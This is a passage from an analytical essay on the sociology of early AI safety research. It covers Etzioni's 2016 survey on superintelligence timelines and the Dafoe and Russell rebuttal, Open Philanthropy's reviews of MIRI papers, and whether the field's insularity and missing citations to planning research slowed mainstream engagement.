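Some alignment supporters knew about the connection. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one participant pointed out that Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, but added that it wasn't about superintelligence. Another attributed his opinion to motivated reasoning and a huge blind spot. A third disagreed, writing that Etzioni was entitled to ask for a rigorous argument that general intelligence brings autonomy with it, and that people on the forum hadn't given him one.

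In September 2016 Etzioni wrote an article in *MIT Technology Review* that disputed that experts see superintelligence as a threat. The article criticized *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that AAAI had asked 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never.

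Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted this as evidence that he wasn't worried. They compared the survey with Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell have the better argument, since somebody can expect a danger in 40 years and still think it deserves work now. Etzioni apologised for quoting a comparison of Bostrom with Donald Trump, but still disagreed on the substance.

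By then, MIRI, Russell and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues had all cited his 1994 paper, but he still wrote the article. He may not have noticed the citations, and citing a paper in a single sentence is very different from building on its method. But his essay's main objection and his survey were about when superintelligence would arrive and whether it would have goals of its own, not about credit for earlier work.

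Etzioni's later proposals also moved away from the 1994 rules. Robohub's *Isaac Asimov’s 3 laws of AI* (2017) reports three updated laws that he had suggested in the *New York Times*. An AI system would have to obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it isn't human, and keep or share confidential information only with permission from its source. Most of these rules could be enforced legally, without building them into a planner. Etzioni still thought that autonomous systems needed rules, so a paper that began with a destructive softbot would probably have interested him more than one that began with an intelligence explosion, but agreeing about the softbot wouldn't have brought him closer to Bostrom's views.

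The public argument in these years was mostly about which experts agreed with each side, and much less about which papers anybody had read. Naam listed AI researchers who weren't alarmed, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied with a list of prominent researchers who were.

### What the reviewers of MIRI's papers complained about

Technical reviewers look at reference lists more closely than newspaper readers do. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outside specialists and four by the funder's technical advisers. On the review form, Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers whether each paper had drawn on the most important prior work.

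| MIRI paper | Prior work that reviewers raised | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Other theorem-proving research, though the outside reviewer was satisfied with the references | Practical AI systems are unlikely to reason mainly by proving theorems |
| "Inductive Coherence" | E. Mark Gold's work on learning languages, and research on the complexity of proofs | The method is extremely slow, and its use for real decisions is unclear |
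| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Several papers on learning from delayed feedback | The assumptions are unrealistic and the proofs have gaps |

The third paper is the best evidence that missing references damage credibility. It is about learning from predictions when the correct answers may arrive very late. One outside reviewer listed nine works on delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed, and said it had also misdescribed one it cited. This reviewer thought an existing framework would have worked perfectly well and that a competent specialist could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other outside reviewer considered the setting new but thought a good graduate student could reproduce the results in a day or two.

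A specialist noticed that the authors had rebuilt part of the subject in unfamiliar notation and marked them down for it, much like the planning professor who finds her seminar's reading missing from a paper on AI risk. However, the missing works were in learning theory, and none of the nine reviewers complained about missing research on safe agents. The closest remark was that work on decisions under computational limits goes back to Russell and Horvitz, but that concerns a different part of Horvitz's research.

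Open Philanthropy chose its outside reviewers for their knowledge of logic and learning theory, so they might not have recognised a gap in the planning literature. A reviewer from Weld's or Tambe's field could have listed different missing references. The reviews therefore show how missing references can hurt, but they are weak evidence of how much harm these particular omissions did.

The most common objection was about relevance. One adviser expected advanced systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps, and was "really unexcited" about the theorem-prover paper as safety research. Another wanted theory about real learning systems, such as work on Q-learning's known tendency to overrate its options and the algorithm that corrects it. Citing Gordon's finite-state plans would have made this problem worse, because it would have tied MIRI's work to another kind of system the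 advisers didn't expect anyone to build.

One outside reviewer, who was enthusiastic about the general area, had looked at two or three more MIRI papers and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI was deliberately approaching these problems differently from most of the field. In effect, MIRI had accepted some loss of standing in order to work on unusual questions. The loss was limited, since Open Philanthropy made the $500,000 grant despite "strong reservations" about the research.

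### The case for a larger cost

A critic could reply that these are the wrong people to look at. Etzioni had a public position to defend, and the reviewers were paid or invited to judge. The researchers who matter most may be those who never engaged with alignment research because it seemed unrelated to their work. An assistant professor of AI planning in 2015 might have had a student work on AI risk if she had found her own subject on the first page of a paper about it.

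Events after the open letter give this some support. In its 2016 annual report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed that its letters had helped make AI safety a much more mainstream research topic. FLI was judging its own work, but other evidence supports the claim. Etopia News (2015) reported that Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president and a former member of the sceptical panel, took an FLI grant to study how systems can detect and explain anomalies. FLI's campaign reached more mainstream researchers than any other, and its research document quoted Weld and Etzioni and used categories that verification researchers would recognise.

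The quotation probably had little to do with it. Musk gave the campaign $10 million, one of its leaders had co-written the standard AI textbook, and it happened to begin just as deep learning was taking off. But it may well have helped to frame the problem so that planning and verification researchers could see how they might contribute, which MIRI's papers from the same years seldom did.

McIlraith's work gives a rough idea of the possible delay. Her group began studying side effects in planning only in 2022, after reading papers on MDPs that mostly appeared since 2018. If the early papers on impact penalties had presented their problem as one that planners left unfinished in 1994, her group or a similar one might have started two or three years sooner. They could then have worked on side effects for other agents while impact penalties were still new. This estimate is plausible, but it is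 based on one group, whose members might have been busy with other work.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that community-building and research in AI safety reinforce each other. A newcomer may find her reading list, job and audience within the same community, and so have little reason to look in old conference proceedings.

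Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* collects more recent complaints. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In 2023 he asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Researchers in natural language processing have also complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

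These accounts make it plausible that insularity did harm, and the complaint about interpretability is similar to the one about safe agents. But they mostly describe the 2020s, when the field was far larger and richer than in 2015, and none of them measures how a missing reference affected anyone's opinion. They also suggest that missing references were a small part of the problem. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared academics' suspicion of the community to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion, and citing more papers wouldn't have done much to reduce that suspicion.

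The most useful missing evidence would come from people who worked on planning, verification or multi-agent systems around 2015 and never moved into alignment research. An interviewer could still ask them whether they had seen any alignment papers, what they thought of them and whether they noticed that the papers left out their own field. Without their answers, the effect on recruitment is the least certain part of the question, and it could be larger than any effect found in the published reviews and arguments.
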